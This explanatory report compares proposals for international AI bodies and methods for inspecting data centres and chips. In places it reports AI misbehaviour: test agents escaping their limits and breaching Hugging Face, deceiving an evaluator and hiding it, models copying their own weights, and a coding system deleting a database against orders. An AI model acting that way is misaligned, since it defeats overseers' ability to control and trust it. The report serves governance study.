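# Designing International AI Institutions Against Misuse and Against Loss of Control

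## What do misuse and loss of control mean for an international AI body?

An international AI body is an organisation through which states would jointly manage the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by agreeing on rules, checking whether governments and companies follow them, and acting when something goes wrong. Parts of such a body already exist. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence on the technology. Several governments run institutes that test AI models and coordinate through an international network. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, got governments and seven AI companies to back a common text, the Paris Call. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers promised to report known risks and plan ways of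 interrupting their models, and evaluations should cover both malicious use and loss of control. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported a complaint from CeSIA, a French safety group, that the text is too weak.

Proposals for an international AI body respond to fears of malicious use, loss of control, or both. Which of these a body is meant to prevent affects whom it inspects, what it accepts as proof, and what it does after a failure.

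### The two dangers

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a state, a group or a person to cause harm. For example, a state's intelligence service might use a model to find flaws in the control software of a neighbour's power grid, then exploit them to cut the supply. A criminal gang might use a model to write code that locks a hospital's records, then demand a ransom. In both examples, people decide to cause harm and use the AI system as a tool. Of the two, only the state can sign a treaty, so a treaty body can act against the gang only through the government of the territory where it operates or the company whose model it uses.

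Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its developers and operators intend, and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. The best-known example dates from the summer of 2026 and involved AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how agents in security tests at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got past the limits of the tests and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps.

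A few more terms recur in every proposal. A frontier developer is a company or state laboratory that trains the most capable AI models. Training produces the model weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Compute means the chips and processing used to train or run AI, and engineers count it in operations. The most capable models need so much compute that only a small group can afford to build them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars and projects that the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year. Verification means checking whether a state or company keeps an agreement, using methods the other parties trust.

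AI security institutes, such as the UK's, are government bodies that test advanced models. Some countries call them "safety institutes". They already differ in purpose. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that South Korea's institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. An institution works from a misuse premise if it assumes its main job is to stop deliberate harm, and from a loss-of-control premise if it assumes its main job is to keep AI systems answerable to the people who run them.

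### Where definitions of loss of control differ

Experts agree far less on what loss of control means than on what misuse means. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reserved the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice, which guides developers of general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, defines it much more broadly, as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

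Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, applied both definitions to a real event, in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database after users had told it to change nothing. The event arguably counts as loss of control under the European definition, because the users could not reliably direct the system, but not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s, because they regained control easily. They also noted that the *Report*'s wording left unclear whether loss of control includes cases where people could regain control only at enormous cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* resolves this by including scenarios where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

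In a treaty, the choice between these definitions would determine which incidents fall within the international body's jurisdiction. Under the European definition, the body could receive a report every time an AI office assistant misbehaves, while under the stricter one it might receive no reports until it was too late to help.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only at great expense, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. They place the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from the threshold for a national-level event in a 2011 US government risk assessment. Officials could use the scheme, but it is based on few cases. The researchers found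 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, and only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They also used the same cost estimate to measure how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt, so the two scales do not yet measure separate things.

A more thorough rethinking comes from Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. Their complaint is that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is before they describe losing it. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or in their shorthand to "set and get goals". Four things have to be in place:

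- the person or group can choose its goals and revise them;
- it has a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding and intervening;
- it has enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- the goals of its parts fit the goals of the whole.

If any of these fails, control fails too, so people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, a court that has to sift through large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence loses some of its ability to do its work, even though no AI system has taken it over. This also means that control always belongs to somebody, at some level, so one party may keep it while another loses it.

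This definition is too wide to serve as a trigger for an international body, since it includes an airline chatbot that offers discounts against company policy. But it leaves open whose loss of control counts, a question the narrower definitions don't address. Uuk and colleagues take the developer's side and consider control lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer their system. A government whose hospitals depend on a foreign company's model might judge this differently, and so might the model's users.

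Some writers also include passive loss of control, a slower process in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems until supervision becomes impractical. This may prove the more common danger, but inspectors would have no single breach to investigate. The definition used here, with its test of prompt correction, describes events that somebody could report and respond to.

### An adversary, or nobody

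Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "endogenous", meaning that it arises within the AI system, whereas misuse comes from outside it. They want policymakers to keep the two frameworks separate. The separation has practical consequences because misuse involves an adversary.

A state or gang that wants to use AI for harm picks its target and timing, studies the rules, and moves its work to where inspectors do not look. It also has something to lose, so the threat of exposure, sanctions or retaliation may deter it. Much existing policy is aimed at adversaries like this and treats the user as the source of danger. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes how the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic check the identity of customers who want advanced cyber capabilities and can withdraw access. In June 2026 the US government went further and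 ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after a report that somebody had found a way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

Vetting users would not have prevented the summer's breach, because it happened during testing, before any customer had the system. Nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a victim. OpenAI called its models' actions "unintended", and the Hindustan Times, in *‘Significant loss of control’*, reports that the company detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. In such a case the developer may be as surprised as everyone else, and there may be no guilty party. Threatening penalties works poorly here, because a penalty can make a developer more careful but cannot deter an AI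 system or prevent a failure that the developer did not foresee. Containment and response capacity matter more. Containment means keeping a model under training or test from reaching outside systems. Response capacity means having the staff, authority and technical means to stop a system that has escaped its operators' control.

The two risks also call for different evidence. Against an adversary, a body mostly needs compliance evidence, which shows that somebody kept an agreed rule, such as a limit on the compute used in training. Against loss of control, it needs safety evidence, which shows that a system will not cause serious harm, because a developer can obey every limit and still be wrong about its own model. Safety evidence is also harder to get, and Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control may look less proven than comparable dangers with a simpler chain of causes.

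AI systems can also hide what they do, however, so a body facing loss of control cannot take what it observes at face value. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the agents in the summer's tests cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that behave differently when their outputs suggest they have recognised a test. An inspector may therefore meet deception with no government or company behind it, which leaves nobody to deter with sanctions. Uuk and colleagues also note that an AI system's skill at persuading people, or at copying itself to new machines, matters for both misuse and loss of control, so the same tests can serve both purposes.

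### Cases that belong to both

Stealing a model's weights looks like misuse, because a person chose to do it and the model may do exactly what the thief wants. The developer has also lost control of the model, and describing the theft that way could confuse a negotiation. Stix and colleagues found US defence documents that use "loss of control" for an adversary seizing a nuclear or autonomous weapon, which is nearly the reverse of what AI researchers mean. Theft can also lead to loss of control in the researchers' sense, since a thief who runs the model without the developer's monitoring and staff may be less able than the developer to stop it, and nobody can recall weights that have left the developer's hands. A copy on a foreign server does not prove that people stole it, because a model could in principle copy its own weights there, an ability researchers test for. The *International AI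 Safety Report 2026* cites a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers, but adds that current models cannot reliably complete key steps of self-replication.

Someone might also deliberately build a system to act without oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two possible motives, malice and a sincere belief that people should have less control over AI, and adds that some users may want to remove restrictions out of emotional attachment to a system. It considers both the number of such people and their ability to do this very uncertain. The threat of punishment might deter the person responsible until the system is released, but afterwards that person may have no more power to stop it than anyone else. A body with only investigators could look into who was responsible but would have no means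 of ending the harm.

The hardest case is a state that tolerates a known danger. A government might learn from its own institute's tests that a laboratory on its territory cannot reliably stop its newest system, and let the work continue because the system is useful. This is not misuse, because the government wants no harm, but it could hardly claim surprise if harm followed. Blame would depend on what the government knew, and developers have most of that knowledge because they see safety problems during training that outsiders do not. A rule that punished only knowing tolerance would give governments a reason not to ask about dangers. The motive may also be rivalry. Racing or cutting safety work to stay ahead of a competitor, when neither side intends harm, does not fit the definition of misuse or of loss of control well enough to be classified here.

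### The choices that turn on the contrast

Anyone who designs an international body has to decide the following, and the answers may change with the danger they have in mind.

- Whom and what does the body inspect: states, companies, users, computing sites or the AI systems themselves?
- Does it ask only for proof that developers kept the rules, or also for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use?
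- Does it treat developers as suspects or as partners?
- How does a state that has suffered a breach find out whether it was an attack or an accident, and how quickly?
- Which findings does the body keep secret, and which does it share with rivals?
- Does it answer a breach with sanctions or with technical help to contain the system?
- What can it do about racing?
- Would a body built only against misuse catch enough of the other danger, and should one agency handle both?

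## How do published proposals divide the two tasks?

Most people who have proposed an international AI body cite both misuse and loss of control as reasons for it, but they rarely give it equal work on both. Its tasks for preventing misuse tend to be specific, such as keeping advanced chips away from countries that break the rules. To prevent loss of control, some writers ask for little more than a duty to warn other states, while others would prohibit the most advanced systems.

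### An atomic agency for AI

Many proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, described early on what an AI counterpart might do and named it the International Artificial Intelligence Agency.

Chesterman was drawn to the bargain behind the IAEA. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that an international organisation take exclusive control of atomic power, from raw materials to power plants, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1953 President Eisenhower made a more modest offer, under which countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the search for the bomb. Chesterman thinks a similar exchange could work for AI, because the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons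 may come to see that a world full of such weapons would be unstable, while other states want access to the technology. He concedes that conditions are worse now, since the United States and China are both wary of being constrained by outside bodies.

Chesterman's agency would police one main red line, the weaponisation of AI. Narrowly, he defines this as lethal autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control". Broadly, it means developing AI systems that pose "a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable". The same prohibition would cover a state that deliberately fields killer drones and a laboratory that builds a system it cannot contain. Chesterman develops the weapons half much further. He sees no reason why states could not ban autonomous weapons if they all gave them up together, as they agreed to do with chemical and biological weapons. He sees no immediate danger of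 an uncontrollable AI in the sense of a sentient being, and expects states to agree on the principle of human control and then review periodically whether research needs limits.

Another red line would require states to stop anyone from deploying an AI system that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. Chesterman compares this to the transponders that identify aircraft. He considers a register of every AI system unworkable and suggests that systems carry a digital signature in their code instead. The signature would help against both dangers, since investigators could use it to find a criminal and the victims of an accident could use it to find the operator. The agency would also collect and share information about "rogue" systems, much as the IAEA has kept a database on illicit nuclear trafficking since 1995.

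In an emergency, the agency would receive notifications and coordinate the response, but states would remain the main actors. Chesterman expects governments to be reluctant to report an uncontrollable system, particularly if they think nobody would identify them as the source. The Soviet Union was slow to report the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and states agreed on a duty to report nuclear accidents only afterwards.

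Everything else would stay with governments and industry. Companies would write most technical standards, and national courts, legislatures and regulators would handle most uses of AI, perhaps helped by an AI ombudsperson who looks for gaps in the law. The agency would be small if it resembled the IAEA, which had about 2,500 staff and a budget of $700 million when Chesterman wrote. It would depend on the UN Security Council for enforcement in extreme cases.

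Chesterman's account of existing law helps explain why a treaty would matter for loss of control in particular. A state is responsible for AI systems that its agencies use, even if a system goes beyond its instructions. For private companies on its territory, it generally owes other states only due diligence, meaning reasonable care to prevent harm. If it has taken that care, it is not responsible for an accident and need only notify the states that might be affected. Since private companies train many of the most capable models, a country harmed by an escaped system might be entitled only to a warning.

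### Three designs from 2023

Eleven researchers, three of them at Google DeepMind, set out a wider choice of institutions two years later. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, were concerned with "misuse and accident risks", and they mostly handled the two together. By accidents they meant failures of systems that do not act as intended in new circumstances, which become more serious as people deploy AI where more is at stake. They described four possible bodies:

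- A Commission on Frontier AI, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would assess the evidence and build agreement among experts.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments put them into practice and perhaps monitor whether they do.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and give access to countries that could not otherwise get it.
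- An AI Safety Project, similar to the CERN physics laboratory, would give leading researchers the computing power and the models they need to study how to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse.

Ho and colleagues also charted which functions serve which goals, marking each pairing "yes", "no" or "maybe". For the goal of safe development and use, they marked "yes" for building scientific consensus, setting standards and supporting their implementation. Monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips and models got only a "maybe" for that goal, but a "yes" for managing geopolitical risk. The case for the most intrusive powers therefore rested mainly on the risk that rival states would undercut each other's commitments, and much less on the possibility that a careful developer misjudges its own model. Monitoring could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres.

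The paper also shows how a remedy for one danger can increase the other. Researchers at the AI Safety Project would need access to advanced models, which they might use to copy the weights. The Collaborative could use its own systems to repair flaws in critical infrastructure or to spot deployed systems that are failing, but Ho and colleagues warn that any system capable of this may pose an exceptional misuse risk. They suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. Concern about loss of control is a reason to include those same states, because an accident in an excluded state's laboratory could affect everybody. Ho and colleagues say that governance should apply particularly to countries whose companies are at the frontier, though they expect that allied countries may form their own clubs.

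Ho and colleagues left regulation to national governments and did not claim that their grouping of functions was the best one. The same year, their co-author Robert Trager led a team that developed a single option in more detail. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave the supervision of companies to each state. Other states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold specialised chips. Ho and colleagues had raised a similar idea and compared it to states closing their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without international aviation certification.

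Trager and colleagues address both dangers within a broad range of threats to public safety, and each certified state would have to apply the same oversight standards to all of them. Their certificate would show that a country has adequate rules and a regulator to apply them, but it would provide less information about any particular model. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, which leaves out military laboratories.

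In the same year, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a very different body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, designed mainly to prevent loss of control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Developers of narrow AI, which does one kind of task, could continue. The three writers feared that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could escape human control and threaten human survival. They set aside the question of whether governments would accept a moratorium. Because the consortium would build the dangerous technology itself as well as restrict others, someone would also have to supervise the consortium.

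### Control through chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases his plan on the physical scale of AI training. Because frontier training depends on large, visible data centres, an international regime could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Belfield points out that the AI supply chain is narrower than that for nuclear technology. Each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

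His plan starts with national regulation. Companies would notify their government before training a model above a threshold, which was 10²⁶ operations when he wrote. Later they would have to submit a safety case, and eventually they might need approval before starting. They would also protect their model weights more strictly, report on the use of large data centres and pass independent safety tests before release. An international agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes and help spread the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the existing network of AI security institutes, and later try out audits and inspections of data centres.

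The agency would get its power from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The agreement would bar states without an agency-certified regime from importing advanced chips. Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together. He would start with a pilot, gradually bring in the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

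Belfield leans towards the misuse premise. He attributes the first wave of regulation to governments' fear that AI will help malicious actors create cyberweapons and even biological weapons, and he describes his goal as a regime in which "misuse is prevented" and countries share the benefits. He lists loss of control among several subjects that testers should cover, but some of his national rules would work well against it. Regulators who examine a safety case before training, and testers who evaluate the model during training, could find a problem before the system reaches customers. The restriction on chips does much less against loss of control, because it pressures only governments that want chips and have not met the conditions.

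The whole plan also depends on large amounts of compute remaining necessary. Belfield writes that it would be "much less motivating" if training spread across many sites or better algorithms made large data centres less important.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, relied on national power instead of an international agency. To prevent misuse, they wanted states to keep weaponisable AI from terrorists and other rogue actors by securing chips, model weights and the AI systems themselves. They expected threats of sabotage between rival states to deter each from rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They also advised governments to strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI. Their plan binds no state by treaty, and a state that fears an accident by a rival would have to rely on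 its own intelligence services for warning.

### Proposals for a ban

Later in 2025, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned of extinction from AI, drafted an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would check on each other by tracking AI chips and how people use them. Scher and colleagues list misuse and instability between states among the risks, but their main worry is a misaligned superintelligence. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that advances in AI methods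 could make the limits less effective.

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the 2023 consortium proposal and now runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for a similar ban in Persuasion in June 2026. He argued that governments were reacting to the wrong danger. The American government had responded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which has strong cyberattack capabilities, with voluntary pre-release reviews and export controls. Miotti thought neither would be enough against superintelligent systems, which would be agents pursuing their own objectives rather than tools. He also saw no technical way to keep people in control of them.

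In Miotti's plan, the United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement. Each member state would be responsible for preventing its development on its own territory, and the members would use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation to deter outsiders. Miotti believes that states could monitor such a ban because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines it depends on from the Dutch company ASML, and because satellites can detect large data centres. He names no agency to do the monitoring. This is a large change from 2023, when he and his co-authors wanted a single international institution to build advanced AI.

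Miotti (2026) also cites misuse as a reason for governments to act quickly. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in *Time* in September, he warns that if algorithms improve and chips get smaller and more efficient, smaller groups, including terrorists, may eventually be able to build superintelligence, and governments may no longer be able to monitor them. He urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

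Miotti describes superintelligence as AI that is vastly more capable than people, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Regulators could not safely wait for a system to demonstrate these abilities before enforcing the ban, so they would need a limit they can measure earlier, such as the training limits in MIRI's draft. Such a limit would cover some harmless systems and might miss a dangerous one that a developer trained more efficiently.

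### An American and a Chinese view

In September 2026 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published *Advancing human control of military AI*, whose proposals concern armed forces more than companies. In it, two security experts, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, present an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019.

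*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that Sisson and Jiang worry that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a cyber operation, leaving the other government minutes to decide whether it is under attack. Sisson argues that only people should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines that would stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, with further protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", a phrase Chesterman used in 2021. Jiang worries that both governments could accept the phrase while allowing their machines very different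 degrees of autonomy.

These rules address both dangers. A general who hands an attack to an AI system is making a deliberate choice, which the red lines would forbid. A system that malfunctions or exceeds its instructions is no longer under its operators' control, and the hotline would let one government explain this to the other. The press compared the safeguards to nuclear ones, and they most resemble the superpowers' arms-control arrangements and hotlines. The published account mentions no agency or inspections, and it reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the ideas.

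### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Main premise | Who is bound | Functions against misuse | Functions against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman (2021) | Both, with more detail on weapons | States | Ban on autonomous weapons; traceable systems; shared information on rogue systems | Ban in principle on uncontainable systems; safety standards; emergency notification |
| Ho and colleagues (2023) | Both, handled together | States, and developers through national rules | Safety standards; possible monitoring and control of chips and models | Safety standards; expert assessments; safety research |
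| Trager and colleagues (2023) | Public safety in general | States, for civilian AI only | Certification of jurisdictions; trade limits on uncertified ones | The same certification and trade limits |
| Multinational AGI Consortium (2023) | Loss of control | Member states, and through them all other developers | Few of its own; the moratorium also keeps advanced AI from outsiders | A single secure developer; a moratorium on everyone else |
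| Belfield (2024) | Mainly misuse | States, and the largest developers through them | Chip import limits; protection of weights; data-centre reports | Safety cases; tests during training and before release |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) | Misuse and rivalry between states | Nobody by treaty | Keeping chips, weights and dangerous capabilities from rogue actors | Threat of sabotage against a rival's project |
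| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Loss of control | States in a coalition led by the United States and China | The same limits, as a side effect | Limits on training; research bans; chip tracking |
| Miotti in Persuasion (2026) | Loss of control | Member states, with pressure on outsiders | None of its own | Ban on superintelligence; sanctions and export controls against violators |
| Sisson and Jiang for Brookings (2026) | Accidents and escalation between armed forces | The United States and China | Human authority over cyberattacks on vital systems | Red lines on nuclear systems; shared definition of control; hotline |

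The proposals do not show a steady shift toward concern about loss of control. The last three in the table put more weight on it, but the 2023 consortium proposal focused on it just as exclusively, and the two plans in between, from 2024 and early 2025, concentrated on misuse and national rivalry. Miotti also contributed to two of the three proposals that rest squarely on loss of control, so these are not three independent judgements. His call in *Persuasion* came before the July breach at Hugging Face, so the breach cannot explain it.

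The change in proposed remedies is clearer. Until 2024, most of these writers wanted a standing institution that would set standards and gradually verify compliance with more of them. Since 2025, they have turned to prohibitions and to arrangements that depend on the United States and China. Chesterman rejected less universal schemes as too narrow for a global problem, whereas Sisson and Jiang address only two governments.

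Those who most fear loss of control tend to propose a ban, which would make inspection simpler in one respect. Inspectors would only have to determine whether somebody has trained a forbidden model, not whether a particular model is safe, so evidence of compliance would be enough. But everyone would give up systems that might have been safe, and the ban would do nothing about a model that stays below the limit and still gets out of control.

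### Work that the proposals leave undone

Response capacity is the largest gap. Chesterman comes closest to filling it, with an agency that would receive warnings and coordinate the response but leave the action to states. Ho and colleagues mention accident response only as a possible research topic for the AI Safety Project. Belfield would let governments halt a training run that breaks the rules, but that is of little use once a system is running on somebody else's servers. Jiang's hotline would help two governments understand an incident, but the government that made the call would still have to stop the system on its own. States went further than any of these proposals in 1986, when they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents and also concluded a convention on assistance.

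Containment also receives little attention. The security measures Belfield describes are meant to prevent theft of model weights, and a laboratory could satisfy them while its own model was able to reach outside systems during a test. Chesterman discusses a precedent from biology, the Asilomar conference of 1975, where researchers agreed to match the containment of gene-splicing experiments to their estimated risk and to defer some experiments they could not contain. Many governments soon turned the guidelines into law or conditions of funding. Chesterman doubts that a similar meeting would work for AI, because the biologists nearly all worked at public institutions and trusted each other to respect a moratorium, while AI developers compete. An international agency could still adopt the rule itself, that a laboratory must show it can contain an experiment before beginning it.

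It is also unclear who would pay for the damage. Chesterman mentions the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which requires states to compensate for harm their space objects cause on the ground, even when they are not at fault. A similar rule would suit loss of control, where there may be nobody to blame, but he does not make it part of his proposed agency's work. Trager and colleagues would build on national liability rules, so a foreign victim would depend on the law of the country where the developer is based.

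None of these proposals fully covers military laboratories either. Trager and colleagues cover civilian AI, and Belfield's national rules apply to companies. Sisson and Jiang address the armed forces directly, but their proposal includes no one to check whether either side keeps its word. The IAEA is little help as a precedent because, according to its own official history, it was "essentially irrelevant" to the nuclear arms race during the Cold War.

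## Who and what would be inspected?

Most proposals that include checking would send inspectors to data centres, because frontier developers train and run their models there. Suppose a state has joined an agreement that limits AI training and has declared a data centre with 100,000 advanced AI chips. A private company owns the building, trains its own models in it and sells spare computing power. Inspectors would ask to see different things there depending on whether the states that signed were most worried about each other, about criminals or about the AI systems themselves.

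### One data centre, three inspections

An inspector who suspects the state would start by counting chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work. Every chip would carry a unique identifier, which the inspector would compare with the state's declared inventory. The inspector would also check that the site's total processing speed stays under the agreed limit and look for signs of hardware tampering. A secret training run is harder to find, since a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing. Wasil and colleagues think the chips would probably have to keep logs of their own activity, which the inspector could compare with the company's records.

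Military use is even harder to inspect. The same chips can serve a hospital or an intelligence agency, and states will want to hide the intelligence work from foreigners. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, advises governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors could enter without seeing other secrets. But inspecting a civilian data centre would reveal little about the software in military drones. The report rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and expects it to be only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

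If the agreement aims to stop criminals, counting chips helps little, because a gang can rent chips that the state has declared honestly. Inspectors would ask who a company's customers are, how it checked their identity, whether its staff can cut off a dangerous account, and how well it protects its model weights against theft. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), on American export controls, covers where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. International proposals focus mostly on location. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven include a register of chip locations, but only two would require companies that rent out compute to check who their customers are.

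Even if the state has declared every chip and every customer is honest, the company could still be training a system that it cannot control. An inspector with a loss-of-control mandate would therefore have to examine the developer's own work, including its training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that restricts certain kinds of research. Organisations likely to do such research would declare themselves, and an AI system would screen their code, experiment logs and documents. It would flag anything restricted, such as a new training algorithm, without showing commercial details to human inspectors. Full-time auditors would also work inside selected organisations. Inspectors would need to know that the screening happens every time, that nobody has manipulated the screening AI, and that the AI is not sabotaging the checks, which would itself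 be a loss-of-control problem.

The inspector would also check containment, including which networks and outside services a model under test can reach and who can cut the connection. The company's logs of its own AI agents might show actions that nobody had ordered, and whether any employee had been reading the logs. Whether employees read them matters because OpenAI noticed the summer's breach so late.

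The share of AI research that AI systems do is the hardest of these things to measure. If agents write most of the code and design most of the experiments for their successors, the researchers who should catch problems see less of the work. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Wasil and colleagues mention a possible ban on using AI for research that could set off uncontrolled AI development, but leave how to detect violations to future work. An inspector could ask how much of a company's code AI systems wrote, but the figure would come from the company's own records and would not show who had chosen the experiments.

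The risk an agreement addresses also affects how often inspectors need to visit. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections a year, and a similar schedule might be enough for chips, which are expensive and slow to replace. But a company can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon, so occasional visits would reveal little about containment. Permanent inspectors would suit this better, and the earlier START I treaty set a precedent by providing for continuous monitoring of some facilities. For sudden suspicions, Wasil and colleagues suggest short-notice inspections like those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

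### What each method can show

A chip register would follow each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre that installs it. Inspectors at chip factories could help check the register, because floor space and the number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, limit how many chips a factory can make. Owners may later move their chips, so officials could check a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to answer a message from trusted servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* classifies this method as new and non-invasive, and suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for later AI agreements. A register does not show what a chip computes, and officials would have to add the chips that companies bought before it existed.

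*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding form of auditing, which adds destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. IAEA inspectors partly cover the time between visits by securing nuclear material with numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened them. Wasil and colleagues see these seals as the best precedent for inspecting hardware in detail.

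Monitoring devices could also cover the time between visits. Engineers can build a monitor into the chip or place it elsewhere, such as in network equipment. Nvidia set a commercial precedent for the first approach by selling graphics chips that detect whether their owners are using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But Harack and colleagues expect new monitors inside AI chips to take years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then sell enough of them to matter. Rival states also could not examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. Monitors outside the chip might be ready after several months of focused work, though Harack and colleagues say the cost and difficulty of installing them at scale are still unclear.

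In their scheme for outside monitors, the monitor computes a short string called a cryptographic commitment as data passes through the network. The commitment conceals the data but lets the company prove later that it has not changed the data. The company then sends the real data, including its code, in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that rival states have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitment, run tests on it and release only the results. Inspectors would learn whether a training run broke the rules without seeing the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips when the two sides have no processor that both trust.

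These records could also help against loss of control, since they would include any contact between a model and a system it was not supposed to reach. But inspectors might learn of the contact only afterwards. Harack and colleagues rate rules about data-centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable within five years, given serious effort. They rate agreements to detect and respond to computational emergencies as only "maybe" verifiable by then.

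Intelligence services can work without the other state's permission. Satellites can pick up a data centre's heat and cooling equipment, and analysts can study electricity use, customs records and large payments. Analysts can also estimate from a site's power consumption how many operations it performs, but Wasil and colleagues think this may reveal only large violations. Harack and colleagues value intelligence mainly for checking whether a state has declared all its sites. They doubt that spying could reliably reveal everything a rival's data centres compute.

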